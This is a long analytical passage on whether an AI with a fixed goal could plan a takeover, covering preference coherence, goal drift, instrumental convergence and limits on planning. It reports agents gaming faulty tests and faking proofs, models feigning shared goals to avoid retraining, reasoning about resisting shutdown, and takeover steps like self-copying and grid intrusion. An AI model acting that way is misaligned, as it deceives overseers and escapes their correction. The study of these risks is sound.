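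The reply seems right, though it only shows that capable agents could have gaps in their preferences, not that they will. Gaps also have odd consequences. Economists often represent an agent with such gaps by a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable rate of exchange, and assume that it prefers one lottery to another if the first has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the rates run from nine paperclips per stamp to nine stamps per paperclip. The AI has 10 of each and can swap them all for a coin toss that gives it either 30 paperclips or 30 stamps. The toss gives 15 of each on average, so the AI prefers it at every rate. Yet the AI doesn't prefer 30 paperclips to what it has, because they are worth less at some of the rates, and the same is true of 30 stamps. It therefore prefers the toss to what it has, but doesn't prefer either possible result to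 what it has. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable for agents that satisfy independence and have incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options.

None of this would do much to protect people from such an AI. More electricity would let it make more paperclips and more stamps, so it still has a reason to want the power grid. The gap leaves it undecided only about how to divide the electricity between the two, and it can settle that by tossing a coin, as the dictator could.

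Some gaps might help if people create them deliberately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for building AI systems with incomplete preferences and with some priorities that no amount of anything else could outweigh, which would violate continuity. It criticizes current methods for doing the opposite. When developers collect people's judgments to train a system, they generally make each person pick one of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

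### When a goal's concepts disappear

An agent can also learn something that makes its goal hard to interpret. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can make any plans.

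De Blanc proposed a method and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five positions. The method looks for a translation between the two models that makes the predictions of each match the other's as closely as possible, in both directions. If the agent converts a position in the new model into the old one, predicts the result of a step left there, and converts the answer back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The translation should also preserve what the agent expects to see. A computer search found a translation that matched the two right-hand ends, so the agent should go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

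The new middle position had no clear counterpart, so the method treated it as about half one old middle position and half the other. If the original goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, then under the translated goal the second position would have received full marks and the third about half. That ranking is definite, but nothing in the original goal shows that it is right. De Blanc admitted that the method was ad hoc, applied only to models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computing for large ones.

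Even an agent with a fixed goal can face a choice that the goal doesn't settle. The cause is a defect in how somebody specified the goal or how the agent learned it, rather than a conflict between values, so the problem is technical, though unusually awkward. The agent can adopt whichever interpretation of its goal it likes without anyone's consent. It may also be able to put off the decision for a long time. For example, if every plausible interpretation makes control of the power grid useful, the agent can take control of the grid first and work out what its goal means later.

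De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its model changes. He disliked this solution because builders care about the outside world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal. That is a good objection from the builder's point of view, but an agent that wanted only a high signal wouldn't share it.

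### Goals with no best plan

A complete ranking guarantees a best option only if the list of options is finite. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and each day its factory can either start making them or double in size. Each day the agent waits doubles the number of paperclips it will make once it starts, so every starting day is worse than the next one. But an agent that always waits makes no paperclips.

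This puzzle doesn't arise from competing values, and it is fairly easy to avoid in practice. The factory will run out of steel, and each day somebody might shut it down. If the chance of a shutdown is 30%, waiting another day multiplies expected output by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, so the agent should wait. If the chance is 60%, waiting multiplies it by 0.8, so the agent should start now. Even an agent with no best plan could pick a very good one and carry it out.

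People who worry that a maximiser has no stopping point usually mean that it would never have enough. The paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's thought experiment keeps going until it has used up the universe. This is a problem for everyone else, but it doesn't make the maximiser's choices indeterminate, since more paperclips are always better by its goal.

### Building a successor

An agent that wants to become more capable might build a better AI to carry on its work, but it would then have an alignment problem of its own. Tarsney notes that it may be hard to be confident of having solved such a problem before deploying the new agent. His model sets this problem aside by assuming that agents are certain their utilities will never change, but an agent designing its successor can't be sure of that.

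An AI with a fixed goal could still have trouble telling whether a successor it trains shares that goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how a system that has acquired its own objective during training might pretend to share its trainers' objective so that they don't modify it. A successor could deceive an AI trainer this way as easily as it could deceive a human company.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of achieving its goal alone. It could build a successor with a 40% chance of achieving whatever the successor wanted, but a successor with a different goal would be no use to the agent. Building one is worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that it will share the agent's goal, since a quarter of 40% is 10%. If a successor with a different goal would also get in the agent's way, the chance of a shared goal would need to be higher.

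This technical limit may be serious, but it is only part of the problem that people face. Human developers have to decide whose values an AI should have, or how to combine them, and then get the AI to have them. An AI with a fixed goal can skip the first step. Unlike people, it can also copy itself. An exact copy will have the same goal, at least if the goal is about the world ("more paperclips") and not about the agent ("a high reward for me"). But a copy is no more intelligent than the original, so copying is not a substitute for building a more intelligent successor.

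### The case that maximisers would be stupid

The limits described so far do not refute the third premise for an agent with a clear utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published in August 2026, disputes that such an agent could be clever enough to be dangerous. Heylighen's main argument is that there are too many possibilities for any computer to check. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn and a game has about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

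Heylighen thinks living things cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. An animal that smells something foul backs away without calculating the consequences of every possible movement. Language models narrow their options in a similar way, by learning from human texts which continuations are plausible. An agent that ignored everything except its utility function would lose these filters and have too many possibilities to consider. Broad instrumental goals would make this worse. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, the agent would have to consider hurricanes, rust, nesting birds and every living person, as well as how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites creates a risk of rust.

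This is a good argument against exhaustive search, which a fixed goal doesn't require. Chess programs have one goal and beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. Heylighen grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess and that rules of thumb can make a search manageable, but thinks they don't transfer easily from one kind of problem to another. That may be true of hand-written rules, but by Heylighen's own account, language models have learned a sense of relevance that works across a huge range of subjects.

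Heylighen thinks an agent couldn't use that sense of relevance for an end its human teachers would hate, because models learn knowledge and values together. But "values" here means both a sense of what deserves attention, which any intelligent agent needs, and what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. A burglar and a locksmith notice the same things about a lock but have different aims. Showing that intelligence requires the first kind of value therefore doesn't show that it requires benevolent ends.

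The point about obstacles has a similar weakness. An agent only needs to eliminate enough obstacles to make success likely. NASA reached the moon without listing everything that could go wrong on the way. Expected utility gives the agent a reason to stop, since it should leave the nesting birds alone once dealing with them would set back its goal more than they do.

Heylighen also argues that forcing a language model to maximise one quantity would make it less flexible and less creative, and would encourage reward hacking, where a system finds a loophole that raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. The loss of flexibility is plausible, and could give developers a good reason not to build such systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable, and that trying to behave like a maximiser can do an agent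 more harm than good. A realistic fixed-goal agent would therefore only approximate the theory, and would sometimes be inconsistent. But reward hacking is a failure from the designers' point of view, not the system's, if the system's goal is to raise its score.

Much of the paper is about complexity, which would hinder a benevolent planner at least as much as an AI with a fixed goal, so it doesn't restore the limit from contested values that a fixed goal removes. Its more persuasive claim is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in societies, markets and other systems where reliable information runs out. That would limit what an AI could forecast, as in the mistake about plan X.

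Heylighen concludes that a strict maximiser is astronomically unlikely to achieve the instrumental goals it would need to exterminate humanity. Yet the paper ends with a warning that AI agents able to reproduce independently might develop interests of their own through selection and compete with people for electricity. Those agents would have to search the same endless possibilities. If the number of possibilities doesn't make them harmless, it can't make a maximiser harmless either, so the argument has to depend on the claim that having a single goal would leave an agent unable to tell what is relevant.

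## Whether AI systems have single, stable goals

The third premise is true by definition of a fixed-goal agent, but it is relevant to takeover only if some real AI system is close enough to being such an agent. A system could fall short by having several aims and no consistent way to trade them off, or by having aims that change from week to week. For example, an AI system might spend Monday working its way into the power grid's control software, then return on Wednesday to a maintenance report it had been asked to write. Nobody could predict much about this system by assuming that it wanted to control the grid, however clever it was.

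### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint on a system, and that the constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" therefore predicts that more intelligent agents will tend to behave less coherently.

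The first evidence was a survey of fifteen people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed utility function would explain what each one does. None of the fifteen knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence. But these were the impressions of a few people, who probably knew far more about a government's conflicting activities than about a worm's.

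Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the mistakes of language models. (Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team.) They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 100, and one model answers 110 every time while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, because it always misses in the same way, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's error is all variance, because its answers average out to 100, so its error-incoherence is 1. A system that consistently pursued the wrong aim would produce bias, as the first model does.

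The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent with one another.

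Size had a less regular effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to identify the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

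A forum post called *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that error-incoherence measures the make-up of a model's errors and ignores their size. A third model that answers 99 half the time and 101 the other half would have an average squared error of 1, a hundredth of the others', but would count as completely incoherent because all of that error is variance. An AI that hardly ever made mistakes could get the same score, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post added that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger. A reply from the research team accepted some of these points, including that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The team's summary on Anthropic's blog describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Hägele and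 colleagues regard the result about long tasks as their most robust.

That result is only indirect evidence about goals. Comparing separate attempts can't show whether any single attempt is coherent. An AI might try to make paperclips throughout one run and stamps throughout the next. The difference would count as variance, even though the AI would have a consistent aim within each run. The tasks also had agreed right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

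Still, the result is a problem for any agent whose plan has many steps, because variance usually builds up along the way unless something corrects it. The researchers found that averaging many answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An AI could do this while choosing a plan, by drafting it thirty times and comparing the drafts, but not while carrying it out, because it can't average repeated attempts at an action like breaking into the power grid.

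### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by asking models what they preferred. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them to 23 language models two at a time. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering, and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as

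P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the largest models' preferences formed a cycle, like the one in the freeway votes, in fewer than 1% of them. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, and they tended to value intermediate states according to where they were likely to lead. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

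Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models tended to rank outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion lower, but they also ranked outcomes in which somebody changed their values lower. (Neither result shows what a model would do if someone tried.)

These results concern a model's ranking at one time, and a ranking can be consistent at one time but change later. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and that this pattern fitted larger models better. An agent that discounts this way may prefer $110 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, but after a year take the $100 rather than wait another month for the $110. An agent with a fixed goal wouldn't reverse its choice just because time had passed.

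Several researchers have attributed some of the apparent coherence to the test method. A model that can reply only "A" or "B" can't report that it is indifferent or that it can't compare the options, so the test can't detect the preferential gaps that a fixed-goal agent must not have. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o ranked the lives of people from different countries when its answer scale had no neutral point, but valued them equally when the scale had one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and each gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about its stated preferences. However, developers train models to give diplomatic answers, so a neutral reply could hide a preference.

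In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. A model that prefers a small improvement in prison conditions to a new museum should also prefer a larger improvement to the museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For instance, a model that chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% would fail.

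Models passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average, with scores ranging from 10.1% for a model given only the first stage of training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason. Yet models could tell which of two versions of the same outcome was better, picking it about 97% of the time when they had to choose directly between the two. The largest model in the GPT-5.4 family was less coherent than the medium-sized one. Letting the models reason first helped more than size did, and raised the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%.

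This is a strict test, since one small dip fails a whole series of seven, and most series rose overall. The models therefore have rough preferences, but not a ranking precise enough to settle every choice. They did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on outcomes about living things. Ajayi and colleagues suspect this is because training texts disagree more about religion and freedom. If they are right, a model that learns from human writing may take on some of the disagreement that makes benevolent planning hard, as Heylighen suggested.

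In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when models judge what another person wants. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' judgments did not fit any single utility function. An AI trying to serve someone could therefore lack a clear goal even when that person had one.

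A model's ranking of outcomes may also have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A utility function fitted to some of their choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

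The models could have written better, since the judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to try hard. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so some values did affect their work, though the researchers had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But an agent that ranks outcomes and makes no extra effort to bring about those it prefers is not yet pursuing a goal, as the paperclip maximiser would.

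### Goals over a long task and through training

A person usually gives an AI agent its goal in a written instruction, and the agent may stray from that goal as it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) called this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a main goal, exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the main one, and then measured how far they strayed. Some runs were longer than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Every agent tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure.

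The researchers traced part of the drift to pattern-matching, which became stronger as the record of the agent's work grew. For example, an agent that has spent a long time buying shares to raise money for a charity might keep buying them after it should have started giving the money away. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) likewise found that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

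Drift of this kind would make a long takeover plan less reliable, but it isn't clear by how much. These experiments tested goals given in instructions, whereas the takeover argument is about goals acquired in training. An agent that abandons its instructions might have no lasting goal, or it might have a different one. The agent that keeps buying shares could be confused or could have a goal of owning shares, and its drift alone doesn't show which.

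Developers can also change a model's goals by training it further, so a goal can be stable within every task and still not last. A system that understood this might try to prevent it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports an early sign of the reasoning this would require. The two researchers work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and were reading records of routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3. Occasionally, without any prompting, the model considered that its developers might train later models on what it was doing, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. Sometimes it took this into account when deciding how to act.

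Højmark and Newman called this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting the goals it thought its developers intended. But a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to pretend to share its trainers' objective, which is the deception that *Institutional AI* describes. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking, as the model learned to think elaborately about what its training would reward. OpenAI has observed similar reasoning in its own models and found that it can go wrong. For example, a model may recognise a safety test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing dangerous ones.

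GLM-5.3 shows that a current model can connect its actions with its future goals, but not that it has a single goal to protect. If the best guess is right, this reasoning began as a way to score well.

Bostrom expected advanced agents to protect their goals because an agent that loses its goal is less likely to achieve it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes this. It argues that giving up a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because from that moment the agent no longer has it. If so, an agent can give up its goal without being instrumentally irrational.

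This seems right about an agent that simply drops a goal, but less convincing about one that must decide today whether to let somebody retrain it tomorrow. Today its goal is still to calculate the digits of pi, and it can foresee that nobody will calculate them after the retraining. If it judges its options by their expected effects on that goal, it has a reason to resist.

### Power as a means to mixed goals

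Current models have rough preferences that sometimes conflict and that weaken over long tasks. The argument about takeover might still hold, because it may not depend on an AI having a single goal. If power is useful for most aims, an agent with many aims could have several separate reasons to want it.

Even an agent whose aims keep changing could gain power. Suppose an AI wants paperclips on Monday, stamps on Tuesday, and something new every day for a hundred days. If it spends half its effort each day on that day's aim and half on getting computers, it will end up with only a small pile of each product, because no aim lasted, but with fifty days' worth of computers.

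Such an agent would have trouble keeping secrets. Suppose that each day there is a 2% chance that it puts honesty with its operators first and tells them about the computers. The chance of keeping the secret is about 90% over five days but about 13% over a hundred. Unstable aims would therefore hinder a long deception much more than a quick grab for power.

Whether an AI with several goals would hold back depends more on what those goals are than on how many it has. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, and an AI that wanted paperclips, stamps and its operators' good opinion might hold back for a similar reason. If it wanted coins instead of their good opinion, it would still have three goals but no such reason to hold back.

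Some critics of the hot mess hypothesis think the danger from a capable agent has little to do with its coherence. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reconstructed the hypothesis as an argument for safety, and pointed out that it assumes a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent planner. Human history is strong evidence against that assumption, since people have driven many species to extinction while pursuing incompatible goals, and mostly without intending to. In a comment on the 2026 study, another critic remarked that a tiny worm may be more coherent than a human, but that orcas would be much safer living next to the worm.

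This analogy supports the possibility of harm more than the possibility of takeover. The animals couldn't switch people off, retrain them or read records of their reasoning, and people who hurt animals by accident didn't have to deceive them for years.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* used decision theory to examine the convergence thesis. Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are selected at random, and asked which choices would then tend to be rational. Gallow found a tendency towards choices that leave less to chance. If one button produces paperclips, a second produces stamps, and a third tosses a coin to decide which to produce, then one of the first two is at least as good as the third, whatever the agent wants. Gallow also found a tendency towards choices that preserve the agent's desires, which supports Bostrom on that point.

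The third tendency was to favour choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If its ranking of the four is random, there is a 3/4 probability that its favourite is one of the three, so it will usually want to stay on. But Gallow thought that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. A probability of 3/4 is far from certainty, and it depends on how one counts the outcomes. An agent can also keep its options open by staying on good terms with the people who run the power grid, while a failed attempt to seize the grid could leave it with almost none.

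Developers also don't choose desires at random. They train systems to be helpful and to avoid certain harms, which should make dangerous combinations of aims rarer than in a random draw, unless the training goes wrong in some systematic way. Gallow's result describes what follows when nothing is known about an agent's desires, but people know something about the desires of the systems they train.

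Nathaniel Sharadin raised a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Convergence arguments rely on the claim that gaining power "promotes" an agent's goals, but it isn't obvious what this means. A natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, but that depends on what the action is compared with. For an AI that wants to count the sand on a beach, seizing the power grid may make success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than starting to count would. Sharadin considered this kind of account and another based on how well an action fits a goal, and argued that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. The difficulty doesn't arise for an expected-utility maximiser, which compares each option with all the others and so needs no separate notion of promotion. But the agents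 that exist now seem to be looser than that, so the difficulty does apply to them.

Rob Bensinger, who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, argues that the danger lies in plans rather than in agents. He thinks almost any plan that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious aim, such as running a human brain as fast software, would kill everybody if carried out, because plans that powerful tend to involve taking resources and removing obstacles. If he is right, an AI that only searched for effective plans could be dangerous without wanting anything for itself.

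*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes this argument and objects that it implies nothing about an AI without some assumption about how the AI thinks. No real system picks its plans at random. A model that learned to plan from human examples would first consider the kinds of plans people make, and developers could train it to reject plans that hurt anyone. Bensinger's point is strongest for aims so ambitious that no familiar plan would achieve them.

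### Habits that spread between agents

People already run AI agents in large teams, so a group of agents might attempt a takeover even if no single agent could. The group would need a common aim. Several experiments in 2026 found that agents pick up behaviour from one another, which might look like the beginning of a common aim.

The largest is Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the test. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of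 those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

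Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, the experiments show that exposure caused much of the cheating. Causation is harder to establish outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through a message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have mostly reached agents that needed little persuading.

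In Vaid's networks, the cheating stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Cheating carried over more when an agent began a new problem within the same conversation. In that case, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit depended largely on the information in the agent's context.

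A swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs split into factions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts how one agent found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in a theorem. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others and filed complaints, but could not stop the cheats.

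A shared habit is weaker than a shared goal because it makes agents do the same thing in similar situations, whereas a shared goal lets them do different things that contribute to the same result. A thousand agents that had picked up the habit of skipping a safety check could black out a city, but they would not be working together, and fixing the check might be enough to stop them. A thousand agents that all wanted control of the grid could divide the work, with some writing code while others kept the operators busy, and if the operators blocked one route, they would look for another. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents cut the share that cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%, but agents with a shared goal would have a reason to ignore or silence anyone who warned against their plan.

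## Limits that would still bind an AI seeking control

The argument's fourth premise is that disagreement about values gives people no comfort about takeover by a fixed-goal AI. But people might take comfort from the other things that make large plans fail, including most of Rittel and Webber's ten properties. An AI that knew exactly what it wanted could still lack local knowledge, misjudge how people would react, waste its only chance, or lose to people who changed their tactics.

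### Knowledge on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that economic planning would be a problem of pure logic if the planner had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences, and complete knowledge of the available means. A fixed goal would give an AI the preferences but not the information or the knowledge of means.

Hayek thought no central authority could have all the useful knowledge in a society, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows about a machine that stands idle half the week, and another knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may affect what somebody should do. A ministry might know that a country has 40,000 transformers without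 knowing that one of them overheats on still afternoons. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

In a market, people learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices, as an engineer designing a bridge does from the price of steel. An AI seeking control could use prices too. It doesn't have to run an economy to rent a warehouse or buy computers, and it benefits from the seller's local knowledge when it pays. Scattered knowledge would become a bigger problem after a takeover if the AI replaced prices with its own orders. Even then, it would need to know less than Hayek's planner, who serves "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". An AI that wants paperclips has to learn how to make steel wire, but it can ignore how much people value shoes relative to hospital beds.

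How much a ruler needs to know also depends on what the ruler wants from people. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that even an all-powerful language model could handle the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind. But he pointed out that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not result from a failure to compute the right allocations. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could. False reports wrecked Mao's plan to make China rich, but a ruler who only wants to take grain from a region can succeed with much cruder information.

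People have long hoped that computers would overcome Hayek's problem. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network that would allocate Soviet resources without market prices, and the CIA set up a taskforce to study the threat. The Soviet authorities refused to fund the network. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts this episode and disputes the modern version of the idea. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, for example, argue that AI could erode the advantages of decentralisation because it can process huge amounts of information and codify tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words.

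The essay's main example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She notices his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small changes since their last meeting, but could not list all the cues. If a planner trained a model on recordings of such meetings, somebody would still have to choose what to record, and that choice would rely on the judgment the model is supposed to replace. The essay acknowledges that people once said much the same about driving, and that self-driving cars now work well. It argues that the manager's task is different because she is interpreting another person's intentions, while driving is mostly a matter of seeing and moving.

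The reply may be right, but it is a prediction about what machines can't learn, and such predictions can go wrong, as the concession about driving shows. In a takeover, the manager's kind of skill may matter more as a defence. An AI that asks a grid operator for extra access is in much the same position as the business owner, and an experienced operator may sense that something is wrong. But if the request arrives as text, the operator can't see a posture or hear a voice.

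The essay also argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people wanted it partly because it existed. A paperclip maximiser could ignore most discoveries of this sort, since its goal doesn't depend on what people would like to buy. But its plans would depend on whether a frightened public would bargain, panic or fight, and people may not know how they would react until they are frightened.

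A reader who commented on the essay thought that perfect central planning might be impossible, but that a state with much better sensors and models could still attempt ambitious plans and do great damage. An AI could do the same. Many governments have run an economy badly for decades without losing power, so an AI that didn't know where to send steel might make far fewer paperclips and still keep control.

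### Forecasting how people will react

Rittel and Webber thought social theory was too weak for decent forecasting, and until recently AI systems were clearly worse forecasters than the best people. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a site that runs forecasting contests. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

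Other tests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with people who have outstanding forecasting records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

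We can therefore no longer safely assume that an AI would understand society less well than its opponents do. But an AI that matched the best human forecasters could still make many mistakes, and forecasting contests are easier than a takeover in that forecasters mostly don't cause the events they predict. An AI planning to seize a power grid would have to predict, say, whether the government would shut down the country's data centres within two days of an unexplained blackout. Nobody has a record of similar cases to learn from, and the government would respond differently if it found out about the plan.

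A plan also becomes less likely to succeed as it depends on more forecasts. If it needs eight independent predictions to be correct and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 98% each, it would be about 85%. An AI could reduce this problem by choosing a plan that needs fewer predictions. For example, if it first copied itself to computers in several countries, its survival would depend less on what any one government did.

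### One attempt and many rehearsals

Rittel and Webber's point that every attempt counts applies especially to a takeover. If operators shut an AI down after one open failure, it can't learn from failed takeovers the way a chess program learns from lost games.

An AI seeking control might be able to practise parts of a takeover, as NASA used the Gemini flights to practise for the moon landings. Breaking into computers suits rehearsal best, because software behaves the same way in an accurate copy of a network as in the original. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute show how good models have become at this. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest.

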